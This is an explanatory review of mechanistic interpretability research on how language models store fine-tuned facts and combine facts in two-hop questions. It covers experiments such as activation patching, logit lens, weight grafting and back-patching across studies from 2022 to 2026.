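# Mechanistic explanations of out-of-context generalization in language models

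## What out-of-context generalization is and how researchers look inside a network

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then often on a smaller, chosen set of texts (fine-tuning). Both stages adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Sometimes the trained model answers a question that no training text answered but whose answer follows from facts in those texts. This is called out-of-context generalization when the prompt supplies neither those facts nor the steps from them to the answer.

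Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with about seven billion weights, on invented sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then gave it the opening "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" and compared the probabilities of possible continuations. "Japanese" was the most probable, though the fine-tuning sentences mentioned no language. Over the whole test set, the mean rank of the correct answer, where 0 is the most probable option, was 9.25 without fine-tuning and 0.00 with it. The effect is somewhat fragile, since it often appeared only at certain learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights).

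Other models can recite a new fact but rarely combine it with another to answer a question. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six open models facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models could recall almost none of these facts beforehand. One training question linked the embryo to IGFBP3, a protein expressed there, and another linked IGFBP3 to Mecasermin, a drug that targets it. The test question asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. Across the six models and both databases, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 on the trained facts but only 0.05 to 0.18 on chained questions like this one.

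### What counts as out-of-context reasoning

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues took the term from earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues and gave it a first definition. In their experiment, a model learns from separate documents that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt then asks how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to "What's the weather like today?", without mentioning Pangolin or German. The model succeeds if it replies in German. The definition excludes cases where the prompt tells the model to answer in German or the training data contains this same prompt with its reply, since the model could then simply follow the instruction or copy the reply. Berglund and colleagues also exclude chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

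Evans (2026) gives a broader definition in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context window, the text the model is processing. He gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model reasons out of context if it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", but in context if it first writes that Swift was born in 1989. Evans also includes inductive cases, such as a model that is trained on risky financial choices and afterwards describes itself as risk-loving, although its training data never mention risk.

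He concedes that one often cannot tell such reasoning from a memorized answer, since someone may have written the Swift question down. Experimenters therefore invent people like John Doe, because nobody has written about the language spoken in his city.

To measure out-of-context reasoning (OOCR or OCR in the literature), Feng and colleagues write a fact as a pair (*p*, *a*) of a prompt and its continuation, such as ("John Doe lives in", "Tokyo"). An implication is another such pair that follows from the fact but that the model is never trained on. A model shows out-of-context reasoning if fine-tuning it on the facts alone makes it better at completing their implications. This definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the model's internal process counts as reasoning.

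### One new fact or two

In a two-hop question such as the one about John Doe, the head entity (John Doe) appears in the prompt, the bridge entity (Tokyo) does not, and the tail entity (Japanese) is the answer. Each hop is an atomic fact, a single stored association of subject, relation and object. The new fact can be either hop. In the John Doe question it is the first, and old knowledge about Tokyo supplies the second. Feng and colleagues also tested the reverse order. They taught the model "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model then has to use old knowledge to link the temple to Tokyo before it can use the new fact.

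In the Mecasermin question both hops are new, and this seems to matter a great deal. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) invented 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on the individual facts in all the chains, and also on two-hop questions and answers for 450 of them. On the other 243 chains, the models recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they could not.

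The result changed when only one of the two facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct the favourite programming languages of fictional people, and similar facts, then asked about the real creators or release years of those languages. Without written steps, the model's accuracy averaged about 20%, but it knew only about 65% of the old facts it needed, which limited the accuracy it could reach. They do not explain why an old fact helps so much. The model did combine two new facts when they appeared in the same training document. Small transformers can also learn to compose separately stored facts if training continues far beyond the point where they fit their data (grokking).

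Recent models do better still when they already know both facts. On a dataset of such facts, Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. These figures can't be assumed to hold for new facts, because pretraining texts may have placed the two known facts side by side or contained the answer outright.

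### The communication problem

A training step knows nothing of the question that will come later. For each training text an optimizer computes a loss *L*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and moves every weight *W* a small distance in the direction that lowers it:

*W* ← *W* − η∇*L*

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and η is the learning rate. When the text is "John Doe lives in Tokyo", this update raises the probability of "Tokyo" after "John Doe lives in". Nothing in the update refers to languages, or to prompts that describe John Doe's city without naming it.

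Feng and colleagues treat out-of-context generalization as a communication problem. Fine-tuning is the sender of a new fact, the change in the weights is the channel, and the later forward pass (one run of the network from input to prediction) is the receiver. The receiver has to decode the fact for a purpose that played no part in encoding it. The researchers therefore need to explain how the encoding and decoding work and how pretraining made them compatible. They use the term "extractive structures" for the components that store, query and process the new fact.

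In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show that a model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it from some prompts. They trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw the facts only as statements, while the other also saw them as questions, commands, dialogues and short "Capital of A: B" entries. Both copies then received identical training on new capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y", and afterwards completed that sentence almost perfectly. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a list form that neither copy had trained on, the first copy produced the right capital in 0% of cases and the second in 97.7%. Storage and retrieval are not fully separate, though, since Jang and colleagues could also change later retrieval by shifting the model's internal state while it was learning the facts.

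### The parts of a transformer

All these models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which can be words or fragments of words: "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that introduces these methods to non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises it. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other token positions, always earlier ones and never later ones. Its MLP, a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

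new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream at that position, and its value at a given layer is an activation. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities, which it uses to produce one new token per forward pass.

Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and never back down. Balesni and colleagues explain how this can stop a model from answering a two-hop question, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. If layer 20 holds the fact that John Lennon performed the song and layer 10 holds the fact that Yoko Ono is his spouse, the model identifies Lennon, the bridge entity, only after the pass has gone through layer 10. A written chain of thought avoids this problem because the name "John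 Lennon" becomes an input token and is processed from the bottom layer up.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA trains fewer parameters. It keeps the original weight matrix *W* fixed and learns an addition to it, *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose product has a low rank *r*. In the simplest case, *r* = 1, the addition is built from two vectors *a* and *b*, and for an input *x* the layer adds (*a*·*x*)*b* to its original output. If *a* matches the internal vector for "John Doe" and *b* the one for "Tokyo", the layer adds some of the "Tokyo" vector when the input is "John Doe", and nothing when the input is at right angles to *a*. If *a*·*x* is about the same for every input, the layer adds nearly the same vector each time, and that vector acts as a steering vector.

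Feng and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning, like LoRA, often produces low-rank changes, so with either method a stored fact has no effect until earlier components supply the right input to it. Updating every weight also does not fix the failure to use facts. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, full fine-tuning memorized much faster than LoRA, but accuracy on chained questions stayed at or below 0.61 even when each fact had its own training run.

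### Reading activations and replacing them

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. It computes *W*ᵤ·norm(*h*), where *h* is the activation, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and *W*ᵤ is the output matrix. Lincroft and colleagues apply it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation on the token "Tower", so something about the landmark's location is readable well before the prediction is complete. Later layers may still overwrite it. If the lens shows no relevant tokens, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because an activation can carry information that the model uses but that does not resemble any output token.

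A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can find such hidden information. To look for John Doe's city at the last token of his name, researchers would record the activation *h* at that token for a few hundred invented residents of various cities, fit a vector *w* for each city so that *w*·*h* is highest for the correct city, and test the fit on people left out of it. If the probe succeeds, the city can be decoded from the activation at that token. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this is all the result shows. Some other property, computed earlier, may drive both the activation and the output, and researchers have found highly accurate probes for which pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably control behaviour.

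To find out whether a model uses an activation, researchers have to change it. Activation patching does this with two similar prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations, run it on the second for comparison, and then run the second again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the replaced activation was sufficient to carry the difference. Jang and colleagues applied this method to their failing list prompts. When they replaced the state just before the answer with the one from the ordinary statement form, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.963. As a control, they used a random vector of the same size, which restored none of the accuracy.

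The results of activation patching can depend on which run the states are copied from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" through one attention head and then one neuron. Copying either component's state from a random prompt into the "Nobel Peace" run breaks the completion, so both are necessary. In the other direction, copying the neuron's state restores the completion but copying the head's does not, so only the neuron is sufficient, and an experimenter who copied only in this direction would miss the head.

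*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that patching can also mislead because the new activation may not fit its context, or because several redundant circuits may do the same job. If a model stores a fact in two places, disabling either one may change nothing. A successful patch does not show that the circuit is the only one or that it works on other prompts. When a model cannot use a fact to answer a two-hop question, there is also no successful run to copy from. Dai and colleagues get around this by copying the head entity's activation from one layer to another within the same failed run.

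### Experiments on the weights

Activations exist for the length of one forward pass, while a learned fact persists in the weights, and some experiments therefore work on the weights directly. Weight arithmetic treats the effect of a stretch of training as something one can subtract from one model and add to another. Feng and colleagues made up two relations, "dax" and "wug", and a rule that links them by way of an animal for each city. They trained a model on facts such as "John Doe dax Tokyo", saved its weights, went on to train it on implications such as "John Doe wug the tiger", and subtracted the saved weights from the final ones. The difference they added to another copy, one that had learned different facts:

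*W*(graft) = *W*(other facts) + [*W*(facts, then implications) − *W*(facts)]

Suppose the other copy had learned "Jane Doe dax Tokyo". If it completes "Jane Doe wug" with "the tiger" after the weights are added, the added weights must contain a step from Tokyo to the tiger that works for new people. If it produces only the old answers about John Doe, the added weights contain memorized sentences. They may also contain both. If adding the weights fails outright, the result is hard to interpret, because two weight changes that each work alone can interfere with each other when combined.

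Layer freezing is a cruder method, but its results are easier to interpret. The experimenter holds some layers at their pretrained values during fine-tuning, so that only the others can store the new fact. When Feng and colleagues froze the first 24 of OLMo-7b's 32 layers and taught it where people live, recall of the facts stayed perfect, with a mean rank of 0.00. The mean rank of the implications rose from 0.00 with no layers frozen to 6.50. The last eight layers could store "John Doe lives in Tokyo" well enough for the model to repeat it, but mostly not in a form that let it infer "Japanese". Freezing measures the capacity of the remaining layers when they must store the fact alone. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all layers and may distribute the fact quite differently.

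## Where fine-tuning stores a new fact

Researchers studying where ordinary fine-tuning stores a new fact started from an earlier account of how models recall facts learned in pretraining, such as which country the Colosseum is in.

### The standard account of factual recall

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used activation patching to trace factual recall to MLPs in the middle layers, at the tokens that name the subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) blocked parts of the network to follow the information from those tokens to the answer.

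In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", attention can't use later tokens, so at the position of "Colosseum" the network has no access to the words that specify the question. MLPs in the early and middle layers therefore add many attributes of the building to the residual stream at that position, including its city, country and age. This step is called enrichment. Meanwhile, the last position, "of", receives the relation from the words "in the country". Attention heads at the last position then read the enriched vector at "Colosseum" and copy the attribute that fits the relation, "Italy".

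An MLP can enrich a subject because it works somewhat like a lookup table. In its simplest form it computes

MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*(*k*ᵢ·*x*) *v*ᵢ

Each neuron *i* compares the incoming vector *x* with a pattern *k*ᵢ. The function *f* suppresses weak matches, and a strong match adds the vector *v*ᵢ to the residual stream. A group of neurons whose patterns match "Colosseum" can add a vector for Italy. Fine-tuning can store a new fact by changing the patterns, the added vectors or both.

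The same lookup could also happen much later. The last position might receive only the subject's identity, and an MLP in the final layers might supply the fact just before the model predicts the next word. It is hard to distinguish these two possibilities with activation patching. The activation at layer 20 contains everything that the layers below it added, so replacing it also replaces their contributions. If the answer changes, layer 20 may have retrieved the fact or only passed it on.

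### Swapping weights one token at a time

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, avoid this problem by replacing weights instead of activations. Their study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. It needs two copies of a model, one before and one after fine-tuning. For each component *c*, such as the MLP of layer 5, and each token position *t*, a switch *γ* determines which copy supplies the weights:

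*W*(*c*, *t*) = *W*(*c*, fine-tuned) if *γ*(*c*, *t*) = 1, and *W*(*c*, pretrained) if *γ*(*c*, *t*) = 0

The residual stream stays in place, and only the chosen component's computation on it changes. The program processes the prompt one token at a time and keeps the results from earlier positions, so a position run with pretrained weights can still attend to one run with fine-tuned weights.

Nief and colleagues applied this to four small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, GPT2-XL and Pythia 2.8B. They invented 1,000 films with real actors and described each in five short articles and five question-and-answer or one-sentence texts. After fine-tuning, they prompted the model with the first actor's name, followed by words such as "stars in a movie with", and looked for the co-star's name. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most probable, because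 a film title or a word like "the" sometimes ranked higher.

If the network adds the co-star to the vector at the actor's name, using the fine-tuned weights only at the name should be enough to recall the co-star, since the pretrained weights at the last token can read it out. If the network instead looks up the co-star at the last token, the fine-tuned weights should be enough there, even though the vector at the name contains nothing about the new film.

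| Positions that ran on fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | All or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma (fully fine-tuned: 100%), much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT2-XL, where this route was strongest |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT2-XL |
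| Everything except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |

Nief and colleagues conclude that there are two pathways, enrichment at the entity and recall at the last token. Either can be enough for some facts, at least one is necessary, and full accuracy usually requires both. But in three of the four models, accuracy was close to zero whenever the last token ran on pretrained weights, even with fine-tuned weights at every other position. For those models and that prompt, enrichment seems more like an aid to recall than an alternative to it.

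The words between the name and the last token also seem to contribute in some models. In GPT2-XL and Pythia, using the fine-tuned weights at every position except the name worked far better than using them at the last token alone. Nief and colleagues suspect that the model also retrieves the fact at these middle positions and that the last token reads it from there, but they did not investigate further.

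Changing the prompt's last word made little difference to the results. "Stars in a movie with" ends in a preposition that is part of the relation, so the researchers also tried a question followed by "An actor named", whose last word is not. The results were also similar when the actors were invented, and when the training texts placed real actors in real films they had not appeared in, so that the model had to overwrite facts it had already learned.

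### What happens at the last token

Fine-tuning on film texts teaches a model both the facts and how sentences of this kind continue. Fine-tuned weights at the last token might help only because the model has learned how the sentences continue. To separate the two effects, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" usually can't complete the same sentence when it starts with Cage. They trained one model on one order of the names and another on both orders. Both models learned the form of the sentence, but only the second learned the reversed facts. They then moved parts of the second model into the first at the last token.

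Transferring only the MLPs and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers worked nearly as well as transferring the MLPs and the whole attention mechanism. The output matrix converts the attention heads' output into an addition to the residual stream. Without it, top-5 accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

A further experiment combined three models: the pretrained one, a "task" model that had learned about other films, and a "relation" model that had learned the films in the test. At the actor's name, the hybrid used the pretrained weights except for attention, which came from the task model. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, attention came from the task model, and the output matrix and MLPs came from the relation model. The hybrid reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. No weights trained on the tested films processed the actor's name, so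 the co-star must have been retrieved at the last token. Attention probably brings in the actor's identity, using a routine that works for any film, and the late output matrices and MLPs then turn that identity into the co-star's name.

This differs from the standard account, in which the last position mostly copies information already present at the subject's position. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention damaged recall more than blocking MLPs did. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to method, since blocking a component also deletes information that passes through it. Another reason may be that Geva and colleagues studied facts from pretraining, which appear in many more contexts than ten templates provide.

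The accuracy figures also overstate how well the recall pathway works. Nief and colleagues print five randomly sampled predictions from Gemma with fine-tuned weights at the last token only. The right name is among the top five in four of them but comes first in just one. In another, it has a probability of 0.008, while "John" has 0.901. So the late layers raise the right name's probability, but often not by enough for the model to produce it.

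Each pathway was weaker on its own when the researchers lowered the learning rate tenfold and mixed ordinary text into the training data, but the overall pattern held. The same happened when they fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, each with five rephrasings. Heavy training on repetitive text may therefore exaggerate how well one pathway can work without the other. The models are also small, and the study reports no error bars.

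### One fact, several tasks

In the film experiments, every prompt asked for the co-star in much the same way, but a model might use different weights for the same fact when the question takes a different form. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on facts from pretraining, such as Paris being the capital of France. In a database, every query about the French capital reads the same record. If a language model worked this way, a fact it could retrieve in one task should be available in every other task it had mastered.

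They first followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 saved stages of its training, with 230 facts and six tasks. The model had to continue a sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose the right answer from four, choose the wrong answer from two, or judge whether a statement was true. Write *E*(*f*, *t*) for the first stage at which the model reliably retrieves fact *f* in task *t*, and *E*(*t*) for the first stage at which it retrieves at least a quarter of all facts in that task. A single shared record predicts

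*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(earliest *E*(*f*, *t*′) over all other tasks *t*′, *E*(*t*))

The prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it. The direction of transfer also mattered. Excluding transfer to true-or-false judgements, facts that the model could first produce in its own words carried over to another task on time in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 42% for facts that it could first only pick out or judge.

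Late transfer alone does not prove separate storage, since a model may hold one record and still be slow to learn how to use it in a new format. Elhelo and colleagues therefore looked for the weights involved, in OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair of a fact and a task, they trained a mask, a list of attention heads and MLP neurons to switch off. The training objective had four parts:

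*L* = *L*(necessary) + *L*(sufficient) + *L*(specific) + 10·*L*(sparse)

The first term rewards a mask if switching off its components destroys the answer. The second rewards a mask if its components' activations restore the answer after the researchers replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless placeholders and copy in those activations from the intact prompt. The third penalizes effects on other facts in the same task and on the same fact in other tasks, and the last keeps the mask small.

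They found such sets of components in all three models. In OLMo-2-7B, for the official languages of countries, switching off a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and task by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task, fell by no more than 8%. Copying the activations into the corrupted prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The prompts in these tests used wordings that the masks had not been trained on.

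Some of the tasks were two-hop questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where a given landmark stands. The components for a fact were easiest to separate from those for other tasks when the fact supplied the second hop. Even for a fact as familiar as the capital of France, a model therefore seems to rely partly on different components when the prompt mentions a French landmark than when it mentions France itself.

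This is good evidence against a record that every task reads in exactly the same way, but it does not rule out a shared core. Switching off a shared core would hurt every task, so the specificity term steers the search away from one. Elhelo and colleagues also excluded any component already in an earlier mask for the same fact, so the masks for different tasks cannot overlap. The sufficiency test could also miss a shared core, because the copied activations come from a run on the intact prompt, in which shared components may already have looked up the answer and passed it on. The sets might therefore hold separate copies of the fact, or separate ways of reading a common one. Elhelo and colleagues say that they did not measure how many sets of weights encode a given fact.

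Chain of thought seems to let a model use more of these routes. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off a task's own components reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. Switching off the components of whichever other task mattered most reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with written reasoning.

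### One route without the other

These results predict that a fine-tuned model can store a fact on one route but not another. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo mainly through MLPs in the last few layers. The model can then complete "John Doe lives in", because it needs "Tokyo" only at the output. To name the language spoken in his city, it must retrieve Tokyo early enough for later layers to get from there to "Japanese". Enrichment at his name in the lower layers would leave enough layers for this step. In the layer-freezing experiment by Feng and colleagues, late layers alone mostly failed to support that inference, which fits this account. The film experiments did not test this prediction because they included no two-hop questions.

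The form of the question should matter similarly. A model that completes "The capital of X is" may fail when it has to pick the same capital from four options. Jang and colleagues found this kind of failure when the prompt was a list entry. Failing one prompt is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning did not store the fact, just as passing one is weak evidence that the model can use the fact elsewhere.

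## How pretrained models recall two facts in sequence

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing out any steps, a model has to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono, the tail entity, in a single forward pass. Experiments on pretrained models mostly support the following sequence. In the early and middle layers, the vector at the last token of the head entity, "Imagine", comes to represent Lennon. This is possible because "performer of" comes before "Imagine", so attention at that token can use it. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last token of the prompt. Later layers retrieve Yoko Ono and raise the probability of her name.

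This process is called latent two-hop recall because the bridge entity never appears in the text. It requires a second lookup after the one described in the standard account of factual recall, and the second must happen in higher layers than the first.

### Testing for each hop

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both hops in Llama 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

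To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens to the activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded

*R* = log *p*("Stevie")

where *p* is the probability that the lens gives to the first token of the bridge's name. They then compared this with a prompt about the singer of "Thriller". By chance, *R* would be higher for "Superstition" in half of all cases. At the best layer it was higher in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest.

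A higher *R* might only mean that many training texts mention the song and the singer together. Yang and colleagues therefore also kept the song but changed the relation, comparing "the singer of 'Superstition'" with phrases like "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The share was only 63% in the smallest model but 76% in the largest, so the largest model seems to have used the relation as well as the title.

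For the second hop, they moved the activation *h* slightly in the direction that raises *R* most steeply:

*h*′ = *h* + α∇*R*

If the model uses its representation of Stevie Wonder to find his mother, its predictions should move closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 64% of cases in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model, again compared with 50% by chance. The evidence for the second hop was weaker than for the first, and it did not get stronger with model size. It also varied a lot between question types. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, the predictions moved closer in more than 80% of cases in all three models.

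These percentages reflect only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect counts as much as one that changes the answer. The test also moves the activation only towards the token "Stevie", and only at one layer at a time. A model may represent Stevie Wonder in a form that later layers can use but the logit lens cannot detect, so these percentages may understate how often the second hop occurs.

### Where the bridge and the tail appear

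In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They compared two-hop questions that a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could answer each half on its own.

They read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt. This prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. When the copied activation replaces the placeholder's activation, the model continues by describing whatever the copied activation represents. Patchscopes can detect an entity in early layers where the logit lens does not yet rank its name near the top.

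Biran and colleagues could read the bridge at the head entity's last token in 46% to 75% of the questions the models answered correctly, and the tail at the prompt's last token in 71% to 86%. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average and the tail around layer 17. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the average layers were 27 and 31. The tail appeared later than the bridge in all six models.

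They also looked for the transfer between the two positions. In one test, they stopped the last token from attending to the head entity across seven consecutive layers and checked whether the answer changed. In others, they looked for the bridge in the last token's activation and in each layer's update to it. At least one of these tests found a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

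Biran and colleagues could read the bridge at the head entity in 41% to 78% of failed questions. So a model often identified Lennon but did not produce Yoko Ono. They suspect the bridge sometimes appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about Lennon's spouse. Their averages only partly support this. The bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones by three layers in Llama 3 8B and two in Llama 3 70B, but it appeared slightly earlier in two of the six models.

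### Copying a late activation to an earlier layer

If the bridge appears too late, a second pass through the lower layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They ran a prompt, saved one token's activation at a later layer, and ran the prompt again with that activation inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. Suppose the vector at "Imagine" represents Lennon at layer 15, but the fact about his spouse is in layer 10. Copying the vector from layer 15 to layer 5 lets layer 10 process it without adding information from outside the model.

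Depending on the model and the token, back-patching could correct 32% to 66% of the failed questions, but a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and the researchers identified the successful ones only after seeing the answers. Some successes may be luck, and a pair chosen in advance would correct fewer questions. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions. Dai and colleagues later used a related method, self-patching, on fine-tuned facts.

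Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the timing more directly by inserting the correct bridge entity. Shi took a model's activation for the entity's name in a neutral sentence ("This is about" followed by the name) and copied it to the end of the description in a two-hop question. This worked at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and at layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the entity. Insertion at late layers failed. This is good evidence that the second lookup needs the bridge entity by the middle layers, although these models often failed even when the question named it.

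### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one two-hop answer in much more detail. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that is made up of features, units that each respond mostly to one recognizable concept. They then graphed how the features influence one another and the answer.

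In this graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals together activate features that favour the output "Austin". The graph describes a substitute model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the representation of Texas helped produce the original answer.

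The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Balesni and colleagues cite this work as evidence that real two-hop circuits and shortcuts coexist in the same model. A correct answer alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Shortcuts that resemble composition

A shortcut gives the right tail without using the bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because Los Angeles hosted the Games in 1984. A model may get this right because it has seen Johansson's name near "United States" many times, or it may guess the country because it is a common answer. To rule out the direct association, Yang and colleagues exclude questions whose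 head and tail may have appeared together in the training data.

Biran and colleagues used a different filter that does not require access to the training data. They removed one part of each question and discarded it if the model still gave the right answer. A model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" may be guessing a famous name, while one that gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" may be linking her directly to the song. The filter removed about 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. It misses cases where the model has memorized the complete question, or where a direct association is too weak to produce the answer from a shortened prompt but still helps with the full one.

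Shortcuts can also limit the effect of editing a model's knowledge. If a model links "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono, teaching it that someone else performed the song may leave its answer about the performer's spouse unchanged.

Newer models answer such questions correctly more often than these older results might suggest. In early 2026, Redwood Research tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. With a third hop, accuracy fell from 60% to 34% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 31% to 7% for Claude Opus 4, which still did better than the later Claude Opus 4.5. These tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the models used the same sequence of layers as the open models from 2024.

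### Two new facts, or one

Invented facts avoid most of these problems. Balesni and colleagues used them in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), named after the complete failure of models to combine facts learned in separate documents. They concluded that language models lack a general ability for latent two-hop reasoning. They also tested nine leading models of the time on real facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% in around half of the question categories.

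The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, kept the result for two invented facts but dropped the general conclusion. It added the experiment in which fine-tuning supplied the first fact and pretraining the second. The four conditions compare as follows:

| Where the two facts came from | Accuracy without written steps | Possible direct route to the answer |
|---|---|---|
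| Fine-tuning, separate documents | Chance | None |
| Fine-tuning, same document | Above chance | Head and tail appear together in training |
| The prompt | Above chance | Attention can read both facts |
| First from fine-tuning, second from pretraining | About 20% | None |

When the two facts appeared in separate documents, the models did not learn even a slight preference for the right answers, although training had shown them each fact in 30 wordings. Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, because a model might raise the probability of the right city a little without ranking it first. That loss was nearly the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random between the questions.

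A model that succeeds when both facts appear in the same training document may not be combining them. If a document says that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, the model can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results. Putting unrelated text between the two facts could lower accuracy, but the loss stayed better than chance.

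Composing two facts can be difficult even when both are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that its transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50% on a two-hop question about birth years, where guessing gives 33.3%. Most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

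### What the contrast suggests about the mechanism

One explanation for the failure is that fine-tuning stores the two facts in the wrong order, with the second in lower layers than the first. Balesni and colleagues tested this by restricting which layers could learn each fact, so that the first was stored in lower layers than the second. The loss on two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance, so the order of storage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

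They also tried to make the model represent the bridge internally, by adding a second term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*(text) + *c*·*L*(bridge)

In one version, the added term was low when the logit lens showed the bridge's name. In another, it was low when the activation resembled the model's input vector for the name. Models learned to lower the term on the training questions, but neither this nor two-hop accuracy carried over to new questions. The experiment does not show whether a correct bridge would have been enough, because the models did not reliably form one on the test questions.

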